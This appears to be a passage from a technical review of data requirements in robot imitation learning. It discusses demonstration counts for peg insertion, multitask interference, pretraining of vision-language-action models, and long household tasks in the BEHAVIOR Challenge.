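log₂ N = m/(P − c) + n

where P is the clearance in millimetres, and m, n and c are constants fitted to the results. The constant c is the tightest clearance the system could ever manage. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows even faster because it is 2 raised to that power.

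For a 50% success rate, m is 8.59, n is 7.62 and c is 2.35. At 10 millimetres, the right-hand side is 8.59/7.65 + 7.62, or about 8.74, so the task needs about 2^8.74, or 430, demonstrations.

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 |
| 7 mm | 710 |
| 5 mm | 1,860 |
| 4 mm | 7,260 |

Reducing the clearance from 10 millimetres to 5 more than quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, and reducing it to 4 nearly quadruples the number again. Higher reliability also takes many more demonstrations. For 90% success, the fitted constants give about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 millimetres and about 300,000 at 5. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the datasets the researchers trained on, so it is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the number of demonstrations actually needed. The curve is based on five clearances, with one training run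 for each combination of clearance and dataset size. The demonstrations also came from a script that knew exactly where the peg and hole were, and human tutors might produce a different curve.

The limit c depends on more than the peg and hole. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, and varying only the objects' positions, rather than their sizes and orientations too, lowered it to 1.00. The script's style also affected c. The original script made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole. Another went straight in and failed about half the time at 5 millimetres, but using only its successful demonstrations, Xu and colleagues lowered c to 1.27.

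### One task, 12 to 200 demonstrations

Many small laboratories have the easier problem of teaching a cheap arm one task on one table. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught such an arm to put a green ball in a basket and leave two red balls alone. One operator recorded all the demonstrations by teleoperation, at about 17 seconds each. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each set containing all the smaller ones, then tested every policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls, with 30 seconds for each attempt.

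Two of the policies, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) and Diffusion Policy, learned the task from these demonstrations alone, except for an image-processing component already trained on photographs. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, large policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Their developers had already trained them on recordings of many other tasks (pretraining), and Cowling then trained them further on the ball task (fine-tuning).

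| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

ACT improved in stages. With 12 demonstrations, its gripper usually closed beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100, it rarely missed the ball or lost its grip.

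With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 did about as well as ACT did with 50. But those 12 don't include the recordings used in pretraining, which people also had to make. These recordings count towards the total needed to train the robot, but not towards the number needed to add the next task.

π0.5 stayed near 70% as the number of demonstrations rose above 25, but Cowling can't say whether more data had stopped helping, because he trained each kind of policy for the same number of steps at every dataset size. Training on 200 demonstrations therefore used each recorded moment about 17 times less often than training on 12, and longer training might have raised the results for the larger datasets. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by training for more steps on larger datasets.

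Some choices unrelated to the number of demonstrations made a large difference. When Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 by adjusting only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts, compared with 130 of 200 without this restriction. Diffusion Policy first learned from recordings that began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved, and in 106 of 110 rollouts the arm never started moving. Cutting the pause reduced this to 15 of 150, and the table shows the results after the cut.

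### When more demonstrations seem to hurt

SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy both did worse with 100 demonstrations than with 50. Murooka, Motoda and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in simulation in *RoboManipBaselines*. They trained three kinds of policy on three tasks, and for many combinations of policy and task, the success rate didn't rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell. They suggest that a larger dataset contains more varied movements, which don't necessarily help the policy learn.

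Adding demonstrations may not improve a policy, especially if some of them are poor. When Zhao and colleagues took a quarter of their shirt data and kept only the shorter half of the recordings, which tend to contain fewer mistakes, success on neatly laid-out shirts rose from 30% to 55%. If they ran 20 rollouts per policy, as in their main tests, the difference is five successes.

Chance explains at least some of these drops. Murooka and colleagues trained each policy five times with different random starting points, and the results varied widely. On their cable-routing task, ACT's average success rate was 73%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Cowling found that testing the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements changed the number of successes by two on average. Diffusion Policy's dip at 100 demonstrations came mostly from one trained policy, which failed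 in all 20 of its rollouts. SmolVLA's success rate dipped because the arm more often failed to start. In rollouts where the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 66% of the time with 50 demonstrations, 61% with 100 and 71% with 200.

A fall in one success curve is therefore weak evidence that more demonstrations lower the success rate. It is better evidence that doubling a dataset may not improve it, particularly when the recordings share a fault such as a long pause at the start.

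### Why a bare count says little

Zhao and colleagues also retrained their shirt policy on half the data, 4,329 demonstrations. It succeeded in 85% of rollouts when the shirt lay flat in the middle of the table, but in only 20% when it could be rotated and crumpled. With three quarters of the data, the figures were 75% and 70%. So half the data was plenty for hanging up a neat shirt but far too little for a messy one.

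The same caution applies to comparisons between laboratories. ACT reached 93% with 100 demonstrations in Cowling's study, while Lin and colleagues used 1,600 per task to get about 90%. But Cowling tested the robot on the same table, at positions within the area the demonstrations covered, whereas Lin and colleagues tested theirs in new places with new objects. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing scores even between batches of tests in their own study, because the rooms and starting positions may differ. Cowling's 93% also comes from 37 successes in 40 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 97%.

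In the cost formula in section 1, the number of demonstrations for task k, nₖ, also depends on the required success rate, the conditions of use, the robot's sensors and what the policy has already learned. The average per task can therefore rise as tasks are added, even if the tasks don't affect one another. Suppose a robot learns ten peg insertions at 10 millimetres, at 430 demonstrations each, and then ten more at 4 millimetres, at 7,260 each. The average rises from 430 to 3,845 only because the new tasks are harder. A fair test of Nguyen's claim has to compare a policy trained on one task alone with a policy trained on the same task alongside others, and hold both to the same standard.

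## Does each added task make the others cheaper or harder to learn?

Pouring from a bottle and closing a drawer both require a robot to find an object and bring the gripper to it, so learning one may reduce the number of demonstrations needed for the other. But the two tasks also require different movements, and when the same network learns both, adjusting its weights to suit one task can make the robot worse at the other.

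### Shared representations

Learning theory treats the reusable part of a policy as a representation, a function that turns the raw observation into a shorter list of useful numbers, such as the position of a handle. A simpler function, specific to each task, then turns that list into an action. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, worked out how much error to expect when a program learns both parts at once from K tasks, with n examples of each. For many kinds of representation, the average error exceeds the best achievable error by at most about

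a/√(nK) + b/√n

where a depends on how complicated the representation is and b on the task-specific part. (A third term, for unlucky samples, is usually very small.) The term with a contains nK, the number of examples from all the tasks together, so going from 10 tasks to 1,000 cuts it to a tenth even if n stays the same. The term with b contains only n, so examples of other tasks can't reduce it.

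Arora, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization*, carried this over to behavioural cloning. They assumed that each tutor always acts the same way in the same situation, that all the tasks come from a common source, and that one representation suits them all. Once the learner has seen enough tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs for a new one no longer depends on how complicated the representation is. Without earlier tasks, the tutor has to give enough demonstrations for the learner to work out both the representation and the part specific to the task. Either way, the number of demonstrations per task grows with the fourth power of the horizon T, because the proof uses the T² bound from section 2 and halving the error takes four times as much data.

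Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems*, analysed a simpler case, in which the machine responds linearly to commands. Suppose such a machine has two motors and its sensors report 200 numbers, but only five combinations of those numbers matter for any of its tasks. A policy learned from scratch has 200 × 2 = 400 unknown weights. With a shared representation, all the tasks together have to determine 5 × 200 = 1,000 weights once, and each task then adds only 5 × 2 = 10 of its own. If every weight takes two demonstrations to determine, the total for K tasks is

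total = A + B × K = 2,000 + 20 × K

compared with 800 × K for separate policies. The numbers are invented, and real weights don't each cost a fixed number of demonstrations.

| Tasks (K) | Total with sharing | Average per task with sharing | Total for separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,020 | 2,020 | 800 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 220 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 22 | 800,000 |

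As the number of tasks grows from 10 to 1,000, the average falls from 220 demonstrations per task to 22, while the total rises tenfold. In this example, Nguyen's claim holds for the total but not for the average. Sharing reduces the data needed only when there are at least three tasks, because with one or two, learning a general representation takes more data than learning the tasks themselves.

A shared representation saves fewer demonstrations if it leaves out something a new task needs. If every earlier task involved sliding objects along a table, the learner did not need to represent height, which lifting requires. In *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning* (2023), Zhang, Kang and colleagues therefore require the earlier tasks to be related to the new one, and the number of demonstrations needed depends on how diverse the earlier tasks are.

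Arora and colleagues saw the effect of a poor representation in a simulated swimming robot, where each task was to swim with a different speed and direction. When they learned the representation from only two or four tutors and then froze it, a policy trained from scratch outperformed it once there were enough demonstrations. Representations learned from more tutors always did better. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern with 5, 10 and 20 earlier tasks. Sharing a representation worked better when demonstrations of the new task were scarce, but training on the new task alone worked better when they were plentiful.

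### How tasks interfere

In these theories, each task has its own final function, so tasks affect one another only through the shared representation. However, a robot policy that follows written instructions often uses all the same weights for every task.

Suppose a single weight, w, sets how hard a gripper squeezes. The loss for picking up eggs is (w − 1)², and the loss for picking up hammers is (w − 3)². A policy trained on either task alone can reach zero loss. A policy trained on both does best on average at w = 2, where each task has a loss of 1. Ten times as many demonstrations of both tasks would leave w at 2, and extra demonstrations of hammers alone would raise w and break more eggs. This is interference, which means that training a policy on some tasks makes it worse at another. It goes away if the policy can tell the tasks apart and has enough weights to treat them differently.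 Otherwise B, the number of demonstrations each task needs for itself, can grow as tasks are added, and in the egg example no number of demonstrations would bring both losses to zero.

*MorphAct* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for interference between 65 short simulated tasks in π0.5, the vision-language-action model that did well with few demonstrations in Cowling's tests. The researchers took one training step on a batch of data from one task, measured the loss on the 64 others, then restored the original weights before moving to the next task. Each of the 260 steps lowered the loss on its own task, by 2.4% on average, and raised it on between 22 and 46 of the others. The median was 32, so a typical step helped about as many of the other tasks as it harmed.

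In the same study, different batches pushed the weights in opposing directions in about 48% of comparisons between tasks, and in 39% to 43% of comparisons between recordings of the same task. Much of the conflict would therefore exist with only one task to learn.

### One policy for 112 tasks

Small conflicts in single training steps don't show how well a fully trained policy works. In *ManiLadder*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 112 simulated tasks, first with a separate policy for each task and then with one policy for all 112. The tasks include hanging up a mug, folding a shirt and shaping clay. The simulated robots have one or two arms, with grippers or multi-fingered hands. The researchers used a script to produce 20 demonstrations of each task, and tested every policy with 50 rollouts per task.

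The researchers sorted the tasks into four difficulty levels by how often a small policy succeeded after training on the 20 demonstrations. That policy succeeded at least 60% of the time on Level 1 tasks and at most 4% of the time on Level 4 tasks. The table shows π0.5's success rates. The single-task figures for Levels 3 and 4 are averages calculated from the paper's results by category.

| Tasks | One policy per task | One policy per level | One policy for everything |
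|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 75.4% | 57.9% | 25.9% |
| Level 2 | 40.7% | 24.1% | 8.2% |
| Level 3 | 15.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Level 4 | 2.1% | – | 0.1% |
| All 112 | 33.5% | – | 8.6% |

The joint policy did worse than the single-task policies in all 32 task categories. It trained for 112 times as many steps as each single-task policy, so it got as much training per task. Scripts produced all the demonstrations, and both kinds of policy learned from the same ones, so neither tired or careless tutors nor a clash between different people's habits can explain the drop.

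The figures for one policy per level need more caution because training adjusted only a small set of added weights, the memory-saving method that ruined π0.5's performance in Cowling's tests. If training adjusted all the weights of the single-task policies, some of the gap between the two columns comes from this difference in method.

To find out whether more demonstrations would help, Gao, Shi and colleagues trained one policy on the 16 Level 2 tasks with rigid objects.

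| Demonstrations per task | Total demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 320 | 21.4% |
| 50 | 800 | 27.8% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 29.6% |
| 200 | 3,200 | 31.8% |

On the same 16 tasks, the separate policies averaged 36.4% with 20 demonstrations each, which was higher than the joint policy's average with ten times as many. Results varied widely between tasks, though. As demonstrations increased, the joint policy rose from 12.5% to 29% on tasks for two multi-fingered hands, where the separate policies averaged 13.5%. On tasks for two grippers, it fell from 20% to 12%, compared with 41.5% for the separate policies. All four joint policies trained for 100,000 steps, so, as in Cowling's tests, longer training might have helped the one with the most demonstrations.

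The researchers also tested whether learning one group of tasks helps with learning another. They trained π0.5 on the first group, fine-tuned it on the second, and compared the resulting policy with one trained only on the second.

| Trained first on | Then fine-tuned and tested on | Without first group | With first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Level 1 | 57.9% | 62.0% |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | 24.1% | 21.8% |
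| Level 3 | Level 2 | 24.1% | 19.7% |
| Level 2 | Level 3 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Level 2, rigid objects | Level 2, deformable objects | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Level 2, deformable objects | Level 2, rigid objects | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Level 2, one arm | Level 2, two arms | 12.0% | 13.9% |
| Level 2, two arms | Level 2, one arm | 24.1% | 24.0% |

Transfer between grippers and multi-fingered hands also helped in both directions, by 6 and 7 percentage points. Several of the other differences are small enough that a second training run might reverse them. Still, five of the six transfers within Level 2 raised success, including the one from rigid objects to cloth, rope and clay. Three of the four transfers between levels lowered success, and easy tasks were not useful preparation for harder ones.

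In another comparison, GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a separate control program for each task, using the same 20 demonstrations and up to 20 practice episodes. Averaged over the paper's categories, its programs succeeded about 37% of the time, slightly more than the single-task π0.5 policies. They always succeeded at stacking six blocks and solved a two-armed Rubik's cube task 84% of the time, whereas neither cloned policy succeeded more than 8% of the time on either task. But they did poorly at pushing a football and reshaping clay, which were among the easier tasks for cloning. The practice episodes and the readings of the robot's own position, which the cloned policies lacked, may explain part of the difference. Adding a new program doesn't interfere with the old ones, but each task still takes 20 demonstrations.

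### Pretraining on 500 tasks

Toyota Research Institute had more success with a two-stage approach. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), the team first trained one policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team had recorded 545 of those hours itself, covering 532 tasks, and the rest came from public datasets made with other robots. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of the policy for each test task and compared each copy with a policy of the same design trained from scratch on that task alone. Evaluators ran 1,800 rollouts on real robots without knowing which policy was in control, and the team ran more than 47,000 in simulation.

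The fine-tuned copies did better overall than policies trained from scratch, both on tasks from the pretraining data and on new ones. In simulation, they were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks and significantly worse on one. When the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, the fine-tuned copies were better on 10 of the 16 and again worse on one. The new tasks on real robots included slicing an apple, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel and setting a breakfast table. The policy trained from scratch never succeeded at setting the table in 50 attempts, while the fine-tuned copy sometimes did.

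The team concludes that fine-tuning needs three to five times less data to match training from scratch. On five long simulated kitchen tasks, the fine-tuned policies needed less than 30% of the demonstrations, which the team estimated by interpolating between the amounts it tested. On the real breakfast task, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat one trained from scratch on all of them. Policies rarely completed these hard tasks in full, so the comparisons rely largely on the share of each task's steps that a policy completed.

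More pretraining also helped. The team pretrained policies on a quarter of its own tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus the public data. After fine-tuning on 15% of the demonstrations for the kitchen tasks, each of these did better than the one before, and all did better than training from scratch. This is good evidence that earlier tasks can make the next one cheaper. However, each addition brought more recordings as well as more tasks, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered. (Section 10 covers an experiment by Kamil Dreczkowski and colleagues that keeps the total number of demonstrations fixed.)

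Pretraining also requires demonstrations, which A represents in the formula. Toyota's own recordings contain 64,262 of them. If a new task takes 200 demonstrations from scratch and 50 after pretraining, each new task saves 150, and the total saved matches the number recorded after about 430 new tasks. Many laboratories can use the same pretrained policy, though, which makes each laboratory's share of the pretraining demonstrations much smaller.

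Most of the advantage disappeared without fine-tuning. On the 16 familiar simulated tasks, the pretrained policy was significantly better than single-task policies on three and worse on four. On real robots under ordinary conditions, it did worse overall. The team suspects that the policy often didn't follow its instructions well because its language component was small. A coding error also mis-scaled some of the pretraining data, but a smaller repeat without the error showed little difference under ordinary conditions.

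### Teaching one policy from many

Training on all the tasks at once may also work better with a different training signal. In *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching*, Deshmukh, Mahdi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on eight simulated tasks, such as opening a fridge and putting books on a shelf, with 100 scripted demonstrations per task. Like diffusion policies, these policies turn random numbers into an action in small steps. In ordinary training, the target for each step points straight from a random start to one recorded action, so the targets vary a lot, while a trained policy's own steps are smoother.

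The researchers trained a separate policy for each task. They then trained one joint policy of the same size to match both the demonstrations and the steps that the separate policies take, giving the two objectives equal weight. Training one policy on the outputs of others is called distillation.

| Training | Average success on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Separate policy for each task | 64.4% |
| Ordinary joint policy | 61.4% |
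| Distilled joint policy | 79.5% |

With 800 rollouts per row, the three-point gap between the separate policies and the ordinary joint policy could be chance, but the gain from distillation is too large to be. The success rate for opening the fridge rose from 46% with a separate policy to 77% with distillation, and the rate for taking a picture frame off a hanger rose from 35% to 77%. The rate for opening a box fell from 99% to 83%. Distillation used no extra demonstrations, so the ordinary joint policy did worse because of how it learned, not because the recordings lacked information.

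Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2, 4 and 16 tasks. With 16 tasks, the distilled policy did no better than the average separate policy, but with a larger network it did better again. The ordinary joint policy did worse than the separate policies at every number of tasks, even with the larger network. It received no task label or instruction and had to infer the task from its observations, which may have hurt its performance.

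### Why do the results differ?

Fine-tuning explains much of the apparent disagreement between the ManiLadder and Toyota results. ManiLadder's single-task policies were fine-tuned from π0.5, which had already learned from many other tasks, so they are comparable to Toyota's fine-tuned policies rather than the ones it trained from scratch. In both studies, policies fine-tuned for one task did better overall than one policy that had to do many. Fine-tuning doesn't explain why joint training cut ManiLadder's success rate to about a quarter, while Toyota's pretrained policy did about as well as single-task policies in simulation.

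Toyota had more data, averaging about 120 demonstrations for each of its own tasks. A shortage of data probably hurt ManiLadder's joint policy, especially on tasks for multi-fingered hands. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even with 200 demonstrations per task, the 16-task policy did worse than separate policies trained on 20.

More training doesn't explain Toyota's better result either. Its pretrained policy processed about 123 million examples (48,000 steps of 2,560 each), or at most about 230,000 per Toyota task on average, while a single-task policy in simulation processed 8 million. The pretrained policy still matched the single-task policies overall, which suggests that training on other tasks helped.

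Toyota's tasks were also more alike. The team recorded most of its own data at a table with two robot arms of the same type, fitted with grippers, whereas ManiLadder's joint policy had to control four kinds of robot. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) partly supports similarity as an explanation, although it studied policies that learn from recorded attempts and rewards rather than by cloning. Robots whose data pushed the shared weights in similar directions gained more from joint training (a correlation of 0.815), and adding more varied robots produced more conflict.

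But data from different robots can help when a policy trains on it before being fine-tuned. Moving between grippers and multi-fingered hands produced some of the largest gains in ManiLadder's transfer tests, and public data from other robots improved Toyota's fine-tuned copies. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up at Toyota, compared 89 policies and also found that data from other robots improved performance on unseen tasks. Dissimilar tasks may do more harm when one set of weights has to perform them all than when the policy can specialise afterwards.

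Capacity is harder to judge. Deshmukh and colleagues' small network ran out of capacity at 16 tasks. π0.5 is much larger, but its size may not be enough if all tasks have to share the same weights. Liu and colleagues gave it an extra component that adjusts some of its weights to suit the current camera images and instruction. In joint training on 50 simulated tasks, the component raised average success from 48.7% to 64.4%. They didn't compare the model with separate policies, so the result doesn't show how much of the original shortfall came from interference.

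Unlike a single-task policy, a joint policy also has to recognise which task it should do. Lin, Arora and colleagues found that training only on robot data weakened their model's understanding of images and language. They restored it by adding examples that don't need a tutor to operate a robot, such as questions about pictures. These examples also helped the policy to follow instructions.

Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each task avoids the problem, as Pomerleau did by training separate networks for different types of road. The tutor still has to demonstrate every new task, but in Toyota's tests the number of demonstrations needed fell as the pretraining data grew. Someone also has to store all the copies and choose the right one each time the robot changes tasks.

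## Why are long tasks made of several steps harder to clone?

Suppose a robot clears a table in ten steps, such as picking up a plate or opening the dishwasher, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and one failed step makes the whole task fail, the robot clears the table in about 60% of its attempts (0.95¹⁰). To succeed 90% of the time overall, it needs each step to succeed about 99% of the time.

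| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The extra reliability can take many more demonstrations. In the peg experiment in section 3, the fitted curve implies that 90% success takes about five times as many demonstrations as 50%, even at the loosest clearance. The same movement can therefore need more demonstrations as part of a long task than it would alone.

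The steps of a real task aren't independent, because each one begins wherever the last one left the robot and the objects. Suppose a step succeeds 95% of the time from the starting positions in the demonstrations, but only 85% of the time from the positions that the policy's previous step leaves behind. The robot then completes all ten steps 0.95 × 0.85⁹, or 22%, of the time. But dependence can also help. If every step always succeeds in nine kitchens out of ten and half the time in the tenth, the average per step is still 95%, but the robot completes all ten steps about 90% of the time. A robot that detects a failed grasp and tries again also does better than multiplying the average success rates suggests.

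Steps also combine into a very large number of tasks. A robot with 12 skills can perform 12⁴, or 20,736, four-step sequences if it can repeat skills.

| What the tutor demonstrates | How many there are | Demonstrations at 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill | 12 | 600 |
| Each ordered pair of skills | 144 | 7,200 |
| Each sequence of four | 20,736 | 1,036,800 |

Many of these sequences make no sense, such as closing a drawer twice, but even a tenth of them would be too many to demonstrate one by one. Demonstrating each skill separately is enough only if the skill works from whatever situation the previous one leaves. Demonstrating every pair of skills covers the transitions between them, but not longer-lasting effects, such as a cupboard door left open three steps earlier. If each sequence counts as a task, the number of demonstrations needed to add tasks depends mostly on whether the policy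 can recombine skills it already has.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a competition in which teams train a simulated robot to do household chores. The robot has a wheeled base, two arms and three cameras. The 2025 challenge had 50 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking hot dogs. For each task, the organisers supplied 200 demonstrations that people had recorded by operating the robot remotely. A demonstration lasted 6.6 minutes on average, which comes to about 22 hours of recordings per task.

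Each task has a list of goal conditions, and teams are ranked by a partial-credit score, the share of those conditions that hold when the run ends. A robot that has to put three toys in a box and puts in two scores 67%, but the run doesn't count as a full success. The two measures can rank teams differently. On the public test runs in 2025, the winner fully completed 11.2% of runs and the team that came third overall completed 14.0%, but the winner had the higher partial-credit score, 26.1% against 19.4%.

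The winning entry, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, started from π0.5. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) trained it on all 50 tasks for 15 days, then fine-tuned it on groups of tasks to produce four policies. In a long task, the same view can require different actions at different times, which is rare in short tasks. A robot lifting a radio at the start of a task sees almost the same image as when it puts the radio back at the end. One of the team's main additions tracked progress through the task to address this. They divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the policy to predict the current stage. The software moved to the next stage when two of the last three predictions agreed on it, and gave the current stage back to the policy as an input.

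The policy fully completed 12.4% of the hidden test runs and scored 26.0% with partial credit. A review of failed runs from 15 of the tasks attributed about a third of the failures to clumsiness in picking up or releasing objects. Another common cause was doing steps in the wrong order. Task length did not appear to be a fundamental obstacle, because the policy could still make partial progress on long tasks.

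The way the organisers collected the demonstrations made it harder for policies to recover from failures. When an operator failed a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step, so the recordings contain almost no mistakes or recoveries. A policy that closed its gripper on empty air often got stuck, because the demonstrations hardly ever showed a gripper reopening in that situation. Larchenko and colleagues added a rule that opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common. Training on many tasks also helped. Policies trained on one task never recovered from mistakes, while the policy trained on all 50 sometimes picked up objects it had dropped.

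The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks, including the original 50, again with 200 demonstrations each. The time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time, but the hidden-test results were still much better. In the table, the 2025 runner-up's result comes from Delin Qu, Qizhi Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Openpi Comet*, and the 2026 results come from He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, the runner-up's own report.

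| Entry | Tasks | Partial-credit score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| 2025 runner-up | 50 | 25.1% | 11.4% |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| 2026 runner-up | 100 | 61.5% | 41.2% |

Better models and training methods probably explain most of this improvement, since the number of demonstrations per task stayed the same. The 2025 winners' next entry gives a closer comparison. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) replaced their four policies with one for all 100 tasks. On the original 50 tasks, with the same demonstrations, their partial-credit score rose from 26.0% to 37.1%. They had mainly trained for longer, so this doesn't show that the new tasks helped with the old ones. But they were able to add 50 tasks and keep up the earlier performance on the first 50 without recording more demonstrations of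 them.

### Testing the steps separately

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Skill*, divided the 10,000 demonstrations from 2025 into 235,492 recordings of single skills, such as opening a door or placing an object. Each demonstration yielded about 24 recordings, averaging 16.6 seconds. To test a skill, they restored the simulator to the moment before a human performed it and gave the policy twice as long as the human had taken. Every test therefore began from a good starting position, even if the policy would have failed the earlier steps.

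With an instruction for each skill, π0.5 completed 48.4% of the skills and GR00T N1.7, another vision-language-action model, completed 42.5%. Versions trained on the same demonstrations but given only the name of the whole task had completion rates about six percentage points lower.

If each skill independently had a 48.4% chance of success, a policy would complete 24 in a row less than once in ten million attempts. The 2025 winner, also built on π0.5, fully completed about one run in eight. The two policies were trained differently, but the gap is far too large for training to be the main reason. Some tasks are much easier than others, and in a full run the policy can retry a failed step.

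A model can also do well on separate skills but score almost nothing on the whole task. In examples from three tasks, Ma and colleagues compared π0.5's partial-credit score on the whole task with the share of its skills that succeeded when tested separately.

| Task | Partial-credit score on the whole task | Skills completed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Wash a baseball cap | 0% | 80% |
| Cook hot dogs | 0% | 69% |
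| Make microwave popcorn | 10% | 75% |

In the popcorn example, the robot got through to the fifth of eight skills and never attempted the last three.

An average over skills can hide one very weak step. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 9% of the time, the average is 90%, but the whole sequence succeeds only 8% of the time. If all ten steps succeeded 90% of the time, the average would be the same, but the sequence would succeed 35% of the time. A version of π0.5 trained on 12 of the tasks had a similarly weak step in the popcorn task, where it opened the door in 9% of its attempts, compared with 78% when cooking hot dogs.

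When only one step is the problem, recording more demonstrations of the whole task wastes time. An average demonstration takes 6.6 minutes, in which a tutor could record about 24 attempts at a single skill. A simulator can put the robot back in front of the microwave instantly, but in a real kitchen someone would have to set up the scene each time.

Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, trained one π0.5 policy on 60 simulated single-skill tasks and 20 composed tasks, which chain two to four skills, such as opening a cabinet, taking something out and closing it again. A script produced 200 demonstrations of each task, half of them in cluttered scenes. The policy's success rate was 21 percentage points lower on the composed tasks. Given the overall average of 66%, that implies about 71% on single-skill tasks and 50% on composed ones.

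If the steps were independent and each succeeded 71% of the time, a task with two steps would succeed 50% of the time, one with three steps 36% and one with four 25%. The policy did at least as well as this calculation predicts, although the composed tasks may have contained easier steps. It had unsafe collisions in 32% of its rollouts on composed tasks, compared with 19% on single-skill tasks. Nearly all of the increase came from rollouts that failed. Li and colleagues suggest that compounding error leaves the robot in situations where it can neither finish the task nor avoid obstacles.

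The policy had seen demonstrations of every composed task it was tested on, so the experiment doesn't show how well it could combine skills in a new order. A policy can be unreliable even on sequences it was trained on. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of GR00T on 16 multi-step kitchen tasks from the model's training data, and it succeeded in at least 12 of 20 rollouts on only four of them.

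### One policy to choose the steps and another to carry them out

Hierarchical imitation splits a task between two policies. A high-level policy observes the scene and picks a subgoal, such as "open the fridge". A low-level policy moves the robot until it reaches the subgoal, and then the high-level policy picks the next one. The low-level policy can reuse what it learned about fridges in any task that involves one.

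Each policy also has a shorter horizon. At 30 commands a second, an average BEHAVIOR demonstration contains about 12,000 commands. A high-level policy would make about 24 choices, and each skill would take about 500 commands. Shorter horizons reduce the worst-case T²ε bound from section 2, as long as each skill starts in situations its demonstrations cover.

Someone has to define and label the subgoals, but these labels can reduce the number of movement labels needed. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proposed hierarchical guidance, a framework in which a tutor's feedback can teach one level while the other learns from feedback or by trial and error. Suppose a tutor corrects a robot's run of 12,000 decisions, made up of 24 subgoals with 500 decisions each. Labelling every decision takes 12,000 labels. If the tutor names the right subgoal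 each time and labels individual movements only during the three subgoals that the robot failed, the total is 24 + 3 × 500 = 1,524 labels. The tutor also has to check whether the robot reached each subgoal, and a subgoal label may take longer to give than a movement label.

Le and colleagues analysed the labelling effort mathematically and tested the framework on long tasks, including the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The framework needed significantly fewer labels than standard imitation learning and learned significantly faster than hierarchical reinforcement learning.

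Software can now do some of the labelling. *Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AtomSkill, a method that cuts each demonstration wherever the gripper opens or closes. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, then gives each piece a label such as "grasp" or "place".

1. An encoder turns each piece into an entry in a shared library of skills, and training pulls pieces with the same label closer together, even if they come from different tasks.
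2. When the robot needs a new skill, a diffusion model picks one that suits the scene.
3. A policy predicts the next movements, along with the pose the robot should be in when the skill ends.
4. When the next movement is close enough to that pose, the robot moves on to the next skill.

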